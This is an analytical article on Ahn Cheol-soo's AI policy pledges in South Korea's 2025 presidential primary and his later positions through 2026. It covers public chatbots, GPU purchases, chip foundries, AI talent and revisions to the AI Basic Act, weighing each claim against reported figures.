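Lee published his AI plan on 14 April and visited FuriosaAI, a Korean NPU start-up that had recently turned down an offer from Meta, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung Visits Puriosa AI for First Schedule After Candidacy*. Besides the money and the GPUs, he promised AI colleges at regional universities, more exemptions from military service for talented researchers and wider access to public data. His most contentious promise was "AI for All", a free Korean version of ChatGPT for everyone.

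Ahn replied on Facebook the same day, asking whether this was a second season of K-Nvidia and saying that people who know nothing about a subject just shout "public", "free" and "unconditional investment". The free chatbot reminded him of the public food delivery app that Lee had launched as governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. He called the app inconvenient and uncompetitive and said nobody wanted it, according to The Asia Business Daily, whose English translation wrongly identifies Ahn as the governor.

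Ahn and Lee had argued about the public delivery app before it existed. In April 2020 Baemin, the largest delivery company, angered restaurants by changing its fees. Its owners had also agreed to sell it to Delivery Hero, the German company behind its main rivals. Lee proposed a public alternative. Ahn objected that the state should step in only where the market fails, and that public apps would discourage people from founding start-ups. According to The Asia Business Daily, he wanted the competition authority to punish Baemin if it abused its position, and to have the power to break up the worst monopolies.

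In *Lee Jae-myung "Disappointed by Ahn Cheol-soo's Economic Perception, Reminds Me of MB"*, Lee answered that the companies planning to merge held 99.9 percent of the market. He said the government has a duty to restore competition when it breaks down. He denied that officials would run the app. In *If There Are Any Failed Policies So Far, Please Tell Me*, he said a separate body would run it with private technology and management, and that restaurants and customers would benefit from the province's local currency. He agreed that competition law should be the main remedy but did not think local governments should wait for it.

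Five years of results mostly support Ahn on the app. It opened in December 2020 and handled 68.3 billion won of orders in 2024, then 104.6 billion in 2025 with help from state coupons, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Baedalteukgeup Achieves 104.6 Billion Won in Transactions Last Year* (2026). Public apps charge restaurants at most about 2 percent, while big private ones charge up to 7.8 percent. Restaurants saved at most about 8 billion won in 2025, assuming they paid nothing on the Gyeonggi app and would otherwise have paid the full 7.8 percent. That is about 110,000 won (less than $100) for each of the 73,000 businesses signed up.

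Public delivery apps did worse in other cities. Lee had cited Gunsan's app as a sign that the idea worked, but its sales fell from 9.06 billion won in 2021 to 5.2 billion in 2025, and Busan closed its app after two years. The Korea Times' *Korea's public delivery apps struggle to turn low fees into lasting loyalty* (2026) gives these figures and reports that users tended to leave when the discounts ended.

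Ahn's alternative did not solve the problem either. In December 2020 the competition authority allowed Delivery Hero to buy Baemin only if it sold Yogiyo, then the second-largest app. Coupang Eats, owned by the country's biggest online retailer, later took Yogiyo's place. Coupang Eats and Baemin now have about 93 percent of the market. Lee was right that the market had too little competition. As president, he still wants public apps to reach a 15 to 20 percent share.

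A public chatbot is easier to start than a delivery app because it can be useful to its very first user, while a delivery app needs both restaurants and customers. But Lee's delivery app was cheaper than its rivals, and a Korean chatbot could not undercut ChatGPT, which already had a free version. It would have had to be about as good as the foreign services to win many users.

Lee argued for providing it anyway, saying that everyone should have AI as good as that in the most advanced countries, and that a whole nation using one service would quickly produce a lot of data. He expected this to make other industries more productive and create new ones, according to 메트로신문. His argument about access is more persuasive, because in 2025 the best versions of ChatGPT cost $20 or even $200 a month, and people who could not pay would have fallen behind those who could. The data would come only if people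 chose the Korean service over its rivals.

Kim Kyung-soo, one of Lee Jae-myung's Democratic rivals, proposed vouchers for using AI, the Asia Business Daily noted. Vouchers would let the state pay for poorer people to use whichever product was best, without having to build one itself.

The argument for building a Korean model has to rest on independence, as Lee argued in June 2025, after becoming president. He compared opposing home-built AI to saying Koreans need not farm because Vietnam has plenty of cheap rice, according to Financial News' *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?* (2025). The comparison is a good one, partly because it makes clear that independence has a price. Koreans pay far more for rice than they would if they imported it freely, and many accept this because they do not want to depend on others for food.

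Ahn's objection to a state-led effort also applies to much of his own platform, since his five-year plan and his choice of five industries gave the state a leading role. Lee had described public money as a way to attract private investment, and in August 2025 his government picked five teams led by Korean companies to build the national models. Both men wanted the state to pay for part of the work and companies to do most of it.

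Ahn could have distinguished himself more clearly from Lee by applying his 2020 rule that the state should act only where the market fails. Under that rule, the state has a reason to fund basic research and training, because a company that pays for them cannot keep all the benefits. It has less reason to offer a chatbot in a market where several companies already compete. But the rule would also have ruled out much of Ahn's own plan.

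Ahn also criticised Lee for promising to support NPUs while opposing the 52-hour exemption, without which Ahn thought they would be impossible to develop. That was too strong, since FuriosaAI had designed a chip good enough to attract Meta while the 52-hour limit was in force. Employers could also apply for permission to exceed the limit, and in March 2025 the labour ministry, then under Kim Moon-soo, had made longer permits available for chip research. An exemption might still have helped, because applying takes time and paperwork.

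Kwon Seong-dong, the PPP's floor leader, made a more practical criticism of Lee's plan. Platum's *South Korean Opposition Leader Pledges $75 Billion for AI Development* reported that he compared it to a fine meal without rice, because AI needs stable, cheap electricity. Ahn could not easily make the same criticism because he had said little about how to power his own data centres.

### The debate with Kim Moon-soo

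Ahn chose AI as his topic in a televised debate with Kim on 19 April. He asked where Kim would put the bold investments he had promised, and Kim named research institutes, university departments and start-ups. Ahn answered that the core problem was the shortages of hardware, software, talent and content that companies had described to him. The Asia Business Daily reports that Ahn then said to Kim, "You don't know much about AI, do you?" Kim replied that he might not know as much as Ahn, but "I use it every day", and mentioned ChatGPT.

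The reply was good, and Ahn's own reasoning strengthened it six days later, when he defended his target of training one million people by saying that everyone would work with AI. By that standard, Kim, who was 73, was already the kind of person Ahn hoped to train.

Ahn then asked what mattered most for Korea to reach the top three. Kim said it should use quantum technology to strengthen the basic infrastructure for AI. Ahn told him that quantum technology and AI were completely different and needed separate budgets and researchers.

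Ahn was right to distinguish AI from quantum computing. Developers train AI models on GPUs and similar chips, and in 2025 quantum computers were still experimental and had no practical use in that work. A president who confused the two might have spent money meant for AI on technology that could not help it for many years. But Ahn went too far in saying that people should not discuss them together. Researchers already used AI to correct errors in quantum computers, and Ahn's own five-year plan covered both fields. His criticism would have applied better to Hong, who had put AI and quantum technology in a single 50 trillion won pledge.

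Ahn had also not answered the question himself. He had named four shortages without ranking them, and together they cover nearly everything an AI industry needs. Kim at least had to pick something, though his choice was poor.

Kim also said he would invite people like Ahn to join a committee promoting AI. When the moderator asked whether he would accept, Ahn avoided the question by saying that he already chaired the party's committee. This was awkward because Ahn had just told Kim that a leader does not have to be an expert but must recognise which experts fit the direction he wants to take, and Kim was now proposing to recruit him as one of those experts.

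The next day, an interviewer asked Ahn whether putting experts in the cabinet would be enough. He said it no longer was, because science had grown so broad, and that the president "must understand these matters better than anyone", according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Nobody can meet that standard, because a field too broad for a president to rely on experts is also too broad for the president to know more than they do. Ahn's expertise was in medicine and antivirus software, which is useful preparation for questions about AI but does not put him ahead of people who build language models. In the same interview he promised important cabinet posts to business leaders, so he clearly meant to rely on other people's knowledge too.

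On 25 April, Ahn asked only for a leader who could debate with experts. This was a sensible middle position, and someone without a science degree could meet that standard by studying. In the debate, he instead described a president who looks for experts who share his direction. Such a president may end up hearing only from people who agree with him.

### With Lee Jun-seok at Pangyo

Ahn had a friendlier discussion with Lee Jun-seok in front of Pangyo Station on 25 April. Lee Jun-seok, who studied computer science at Harvard, was the presidential candidate of the small Reform Party. The two had been rivals since a quarrel over a by-election nomination in 2018, but Lee Jun-seok had spent the previous ten days praising Ahn's grasp of technology and asking for a joint event. According to the Asia Business Daily, he said at Pangyo that Ahn made apt remarks whenever people who did not understand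 science, such as Lee Jae-myung and Han, spoke about it.

Both men wanted Korea to have its own AI model. Ahn cited Korea's distinct culture, which is a decent argument for training AI on more Korean material but not necessarily for building a model from scratch. A Korean company can take a published model, such as DeepSeek's, and train it further on Korean texts at much lower cost. Ahn had a better reason in the statement he had published that day, where he described technology as a matter of sovereignty. If a foreign government or company can withdraw a model that Korean hospitals and factories depend on, it has power over Korea no matter how well the model reflects Korean culture. By 2026 he was warning against concentrating only on models built in Korea.

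Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI start-up 42Maru and moderated the discussion, told Korea JoongAng Daily days later that he saw no real industrial strategy in the candidates' pledges. He wanted to know whether they meant to have conglomerates build large models, help start-ups sell AI products abroad or buy stakes in companies like OpenAI. In his reported remarks at Pangyo, Ahn did not say which of these he planned to do.

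He was more impressive on chips. He explained that Korea earns its money in memory chips, which make up about a third of the semiconductor market. Most of the rest is processors and other chips that carry out calculations or control devices. Many of the companies that design these chips own no factories and pay a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, to make them. Ahn said Samsung was falling further behind TSMC in the foundry business however much it invested. He suggested that one cause was that TSMC makes chips only for other companies, whereas Samsung also designs its own. A customer might therefore worry about handing its designs to a competitor.

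The figures support his description. Samil PwC puts Korea's market share at over 60 percent for memory chips but only about 3 percent for other chips. TSMC's lead over Samsung in contract manufacturing grew from 50.8 percentage points in the second quarter of 2024 to 62.5 points a year later.

His explanation is plausible but incomplete. Apple, which competes with Samsung in phones, moved its processor orders from Samsung to TSMC in the 2010s. But Samsung has designed its own chips for decades, so its designing chips cannot alone explain why the gap grew so much in one year. TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips, and its sales rose with demand for them, while Samsung had trouble producing its most advanced chips without too many defects. In July 2025 Samsung won a $16.5 billion order from Tesla, which suggests that some large customers will accept a manufacturer that also designs chips.

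If Ahn was right about the conflict of interest, the obvious remedy would be for Samsung to spin off its foundry. Samsung's shareholders would have to decide that, and the foundry might struggle to pay for new factories without the profits from memory chips. Ahn's reported remarks include no view on a split.

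## Elimination, press reception and Ahn's later position

Ahn reached the last four on 22 April 2025. Kim Moon-soo, Han and Hong had long led the polls among PPP contenders, so only fourth place was in doubt, and Ahn narrowly beat Na Kyung-won to it, as Kim Ji-hye reported. On 29 April the party announced that Kim Moon-soo and Han would go to a runoff, eliminating Ahn and Hong. Kim won the nomination on 3 May with 56.5 percent of the vote, according to Burke's *South Korea* (2025). On 3 June he lost the presidency to Lee Jae-myung, who took 49.42 percent and finished 2.89 million votes ahead, according to EY한영's *제21대정부의정책방향과 산업영향전망* (roughly, "the 21st government's policy direction and the outlook for industry", 2025).

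The party released no vote shares or rankings for either of Ahn's two rounds, so nobody outside it can tell whether he came third or fourth, or whether members or the wider public rejected him. In the second round, just over half of the eligible members voted and pollsters questioned 6,000 people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Moonsoo and Han Donghoon Advance to People Power Party Final Primary*.

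### Impeachment and the party's members

Press coverage treated the second round mainly as a fight over Yoon's impeachment, which Ahn and Han had supported and Kim and Hong had opposed. Before the first round, The Diplomat's *Will the PPP Survive After the Snap Presidential Election* (2025) warned that Ahn and Han might struggle to win over party members because they had supported impeachment. Conservatives who led Park Geun-hye's impeachment had been labelled betrayers, and many later lost their own primaries. Only 12 of the PPP's 108 lawmakers voted to impeach Yoon on 14 December 2024.

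When the JoongAng Ilbo asked Ahn about his weak support in the party, he replied that only 30 percent of the public had opposed impeachment. He said a nominee from that camp would lose to Lee, whereas he could win over the centre. Kim's defeat is consistent with the first claim, but the second is doubtful because polls in April had Lee more than 15 points ahead of every possible PPP candidate.

Ahn's support for impeachment cannot fully explain his elimination, since Han had also backed it and still advanced. The Asia Business Daily's *PPP Presidential Candidate Likely to Be Decided on May 3* (2025) reported that Ahn and Han were expected to split the pro-impeachment vote. Han was probably better placed to win the party members' half of that vote. He had won the party leadership in July 2024 and kept a following even though he lost the post after the impeachment vote, while Ahn had never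 led the PPP.

Ahn's next attempts to change the party also failed. In July 2025 he agreed to head its reform committee but resigned five days later, after the interim leadership reportedly refused to act against Yoon's allies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *People Power Party faces doubts over its ability to reform* (2025). He then ran for party leader and lost.

There is no evidence that Ahn lost the nomination because of his AI platform, or that it got him into the last four. Both finalists had promised at least 100 trillion won for AI, so party members who cared about AI had alternatives to him. In his remarks after the result, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheolsoo Shares Reflections After Being Eliminated from Presidential Primary*, Ahn spoke about stopping Lee and did not mention AI. He accused Lee of dividing the public and running up debt through populism.

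### How the press covered the plan

News reports about Ahn and AI usually led with a clash. Headlines covered his jibe that Kim did not know much about AI, his attack on lawyers and Han's question about where a million specialists would come from. The day after he reached the last four, the news was his call for all four candidates to apologise for Yoon's impeachment and shorten the next president's term to three years, as The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheolsoo Urges People Power Party Candidates* reported. Ahn was partly responsible, because he often presented his views on AI as an attack on somebody else, and reporters with only a few paragraphs naturally start with the attack.

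Ahn had more room to explain his AI pledges in interviews. The Asia Business Daily's interviewer pressed him on the million specialists until he explained what he meant. The JoongAng Ilbo asked him fifteen questions on 20 April, but only two were about AI policy, and two more were about why a president should understand science. Korea JoongAng Daily published the English version on the first day of second-round voting. Its headline mentioned his science background and that he attended the same university as Donald Trump and Elon Musk, a connection he hoped to use in tariff talks. The JoongAng Ilbo's interviewer called AI his key pledge and then, in the last question, asked why he had put constitutional reform first on his list.

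Candidate guides had even less space. Korea JoongAng Daily's 16 April guide covered Ahn's technology plans in one sentence, reporting that he wanted to invest in five strategic industries, including AI. It listed defence technology as the fifth industry, whereas his own pledges three days earlier had listed Korean services. The guide included Lee's figure of 100 trillion won and Han's of 150 trillion, which covered the infrastructure part of Han's plan. Ahn's "hundreds of trillions" was too vague to fit as easily into a guide.

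Ahn may also have lost credit for going first because of that vagueness. On 18 April the Asia Business Daily wrote that Lee's 100 trillion won pledge had started the competition over AI investment, although Ahn had promised hundreds of trillions six days before Lee published his plan. Korea JoongAng Daily's comparison of AI pledges on 30 April covered those of Lee, Han, Kim and Lee Jun-seok, but not Ahn's. He had been eliminated the day before, so omitting him was reasonable for a newspaper advising voters.

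Searches in Korean found no editorial or expert review of Ahn's own plan, though they could have missed a fact-check. The closest is Ha Hyun-ock's column *When Nvidia meets 'K-politicians'*, published in March 2025, before Ahn had a plan. The column quoted his joke about Nvidia and fish-shaped pastries while criticising Lee, and argued that a company like Nvidia needs entrepreneurs, skilled people and investors who can tolerate failure. Ahn would have agreed, but the column treated him only as a critic of someone else's idea.

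### What the experts criticised

The experts Korea JoongAng Daily consulted for its 30 April comparison did not name Ahn, but some of their objections apply to him. Moon Jeong-hoon, an industrial engineer at Yonsei University, said that more than 100 trillion won could not come from government research budgets alone and would need private and even foreign money. Others doubted that a government without viable funding could spend even half that sum in one presidential term. Ahn had promised at least twice as much, and his appeal to companies only partly answers Moon's objection, because he never said why they would agree. Kim Dong-hwan, the Pangyo moderator, made a complaint about industrial strategy that also applies to Ahn's plan.

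The experts were closer to Ahn on other points. Hong In-gi, an electronic engineering professor at Kyung Hee University, warned that a government-led model could slow private innovation. Ahn had made a similar argument against Lee's free chatbot. An alliance of seven industry bodies named infrastructure and talent as the private sector's worst shortages. Ahn had listed both after his company visits, though he explained less well how he would pay for what firms lacked.

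A second round of criticism, on 21 May, covered only the final candidates. In The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Pledges' Presented as a National Solution... Missing the 'How'*, Lee Sung-yeop of Korea University said that Lee Jae-myung and Kim gave too little detail on funding and did not mention attracting AI talent from abroad. Ahn, by contrast, had promised an immigration policy for scientific workers. An anonymous industry insider doubted that the state could easily obtain even the 18,000 GPUs it had already announced, let alone Lee Jae-myung's 50,000.

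### The Lee government's record

The government has since bought many chips, and the results so far do not support Ahn's prediction that a state-led effort would crowd out private companies. It committed about 1.46 trillion won to 13,000 GPUs, which Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao operate, according to *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), a page on the OECD's AI policy site. The state controls about 10,500 of them, and the three companies use the rest. Ha Jung-woo, the former Naver research head who is now deputy chair of the presidential AI committee, called the GPUs its most effective policy in September 2026 and said start-up founders were very pleased. Ha has an interest in the policy's success, but he also admitted that the public could not yet feel any results, according to Money Today's *Ha Jeong-woo*. The committee's plan calls for 50,000 GPUs by late 2030,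 while the science minister's target is 260,000 by 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AIDC Special Act and GPU Procurement Positive... Inter-Ministerial Collaboration Remains Slow*. A planned growth fund of over 100 trillion won is similar in size to those that Ahn and his rivals promised. Ahn's prediction that nobody would want a free public chatbot remains untested. In July 2026 the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, said the state would bear the early risks of "AI for All" and withdraw once the market could support itself, according to the Korean technology newspaper ETNews. Ha suggested starting with vouchers and later charging users perhaps 1,000 or 2,000 won. If people then chose to pay, Ahn would be wrong about demand, but the state's role would be close to the limited one he recommended in 2020.

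### From a Korean model to Korean applications

Ahn's position changed in 2026. In June the US government ordered the American AI developer Anthropic to block foreigners from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls for Korea to use its position in the chip industry as leverage and to develop its own foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to the business newspaper Edaily, Ahn warned on 14 June that Korea could become a subcontractor to the big technology companies if it lost access to AI while its industry stayed concentrated on making chips.

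Ahn had described this danger in April 2025, when he called technology a matter of sovereignty and argued at Pangyo for a Korean model. Yet on 28 July 2026 he told The Asia Business Daily that Korea should not fixate on building its own general-purpose models. He said it should keep the core skills and use foreign and open-source models to build products for manufacturing, healthcare and physical AI (AI that controls machines such as robots). In the published interview he does not mention his 2025 promise to develop large language models as part of his "AI expressway", or explain why he changed his mind.

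Good evidence supports the new position. 장 reports that private AI investment in Korea was $1.3 billion, about one eightieth of the American figure and one seventh of the Chinese. In 2024 Korea produced one notable AI model, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China. Kwak Gyu-tae of Soonchunhyang University, one of the experts in the April 2025 comparison, recommended that Korea admit it was behind and follow quickly, fifteen months before Ahn reached a similar view.

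Ahn's argument rests on a comparison with the personal computer. He said Koreans built the Hangul word processor, his own V3 and the internet companies Naver and Daum on top of DOS and Windows, which they did not write. This is a fair example of a country earning money from platforms it does not own, and Ahn knows that business better than most politicians. But relying on those platforms also left the Korean firms exposed. In 1998 the struggling company behind Hangul agreed to stop developing it in return for investment from Microsoft, and backed out only after a public campaign to save the program. Koreans also did not have to worry that Washington would cut off their copies of Windows, whereas the June order showed that it could cut off their access to AI models.

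Open-source models only partly solve this problem, since a company can keep running its own copy but Korea would still depend on others for the next version. Ahn's June warning and July advice are therefore consistent only if Korean firms rely mainly on models they can run themselves and keep enough expertise to improve them. He asked for the expertise but treated foreign and open-source models alike.

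He also exaggerated when he warned against concentrating all of the nation's resources on home-built models. The government planned to spend about 530 billion won on them by 2027, according to 장, which is around half a percent of the planned growth fund. The models received a larger share of computing, with 3,000 of the 10,000 state GPUs itemised by use in The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026). The other 7,000 went to research, industry and national projects. Ha said in September that Korea should quickly combine AI with its strength in manufacturing, so he and Ahn disagree less about applications than the interview suggests.

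Ahn still wanted to train AI on Korean historical and cultural texts, but he no longer thought this required a Korean general-purpose model.

### Quantum computing and energy

Ahn told the newspaper that the government was too focused on AI. He named AI, quantum computing and energy as the technologies that would change society most over the next five to ten years, and said policies and budgets should cover all three together. He wanted one presidential chief for all of science and technology, with separate secretaries for AI, quantum computing and small modular reactors, which are nuclear reactors small enough for factories to build in sections.

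In the April 2025 debate, Ahn had insisted to Kim Moon-soo on keeping AI and quantum technology apart. He could reconcile the two statements by giving each field its own team and funding within a common plan. Still, he now says that progress in quantum computing could affect the future of AI, which is closer to the answer he mocked Kim for giving. His complaint about focus is also striking because he had promised the JoongAng Ilbo to revive the economy through "the war for global artificial intelligence (AI) supremacy".

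The link with energy fills a gap in his campaign platform and builds on the interest he showed in small reactors in 2021. Korea does not expect to run its first small reactor until the mid-2030s, so data centres built before then will need electricity from existing plants, new renewable capacity or gas.

### Revising the AI Basic Act every year

The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and Ahn now wants the Assembly to revise it at least once a year. He accepts rules against fundamental risks but thinks the law should lean towards promoting industry, arguing that a country that is behind should not regulate as strictly as the leaders do. The premise is a little odd, because the United States, which leads the field, has no comprehensive federal AI law. Ahn made no reported pledge on the act during the 2025 campaign, so this is more an addition to his platform than a reversal.

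Lawmakers introduced nine amendments to the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to An Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (roughly, "from managing high-risk AI to easing labelling, some ten amendments to the AI Basic Act"). Ahn's bill, from 26 July, divides the duty to label AI-generated material. Developers would have to add a machine-readable mark, and companies offering services based on their models would have to add a label that people can recognise. This would make it harder for each to blame the other for a missing label. The bill does not deal with dangerous models, which another PPP lawmaker, Kim Sung-won, addressed in a bill letting the state designate and manage them. Protection against dangerous models remains a small part of Ahn's programme, as it was in 2025.

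Ahn blames slow lawmaking on the Assembly committee that handles both science and broadcasting, where party fights over broadcasting crowd out everything else. He would split the committee in two, which seems more useful than a yearly deadline that the same committee could miss. Frequent revision also burdens companies, which must keep changing how they comply. According to ETNews, Ha said in November 2026 that the government would make the act the basis for all ministries' AI legislation so that firms could predict the rules. A yearly review could serve that aim if the Assembly passed its amendments in one package instead of as they came.

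Ahn no longer set a numerical target for talent. He said Korea had once attracted people back from study abroad but was now losing them, and asked for looser rules so that professors could also work as company executives or start firms. He welcomed the news that a Seoul National University professor was doing this at Samsung Electronics. This proposal is much smaller than training a million people and is aimed at a different group, the few researchers foreign employers most want. A government could also carry it out within a year. Ahn still wanted more scientists and entrepreneurs in politics, this time in the Assembly.

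Ahn does not appear to have made any major statement on AI since. On 12 August 2026, in a party quarrel, he demanded that the PPP deny lawmakers loyal to Han Dong-hoon nominations for the next general election, according to ETNews.
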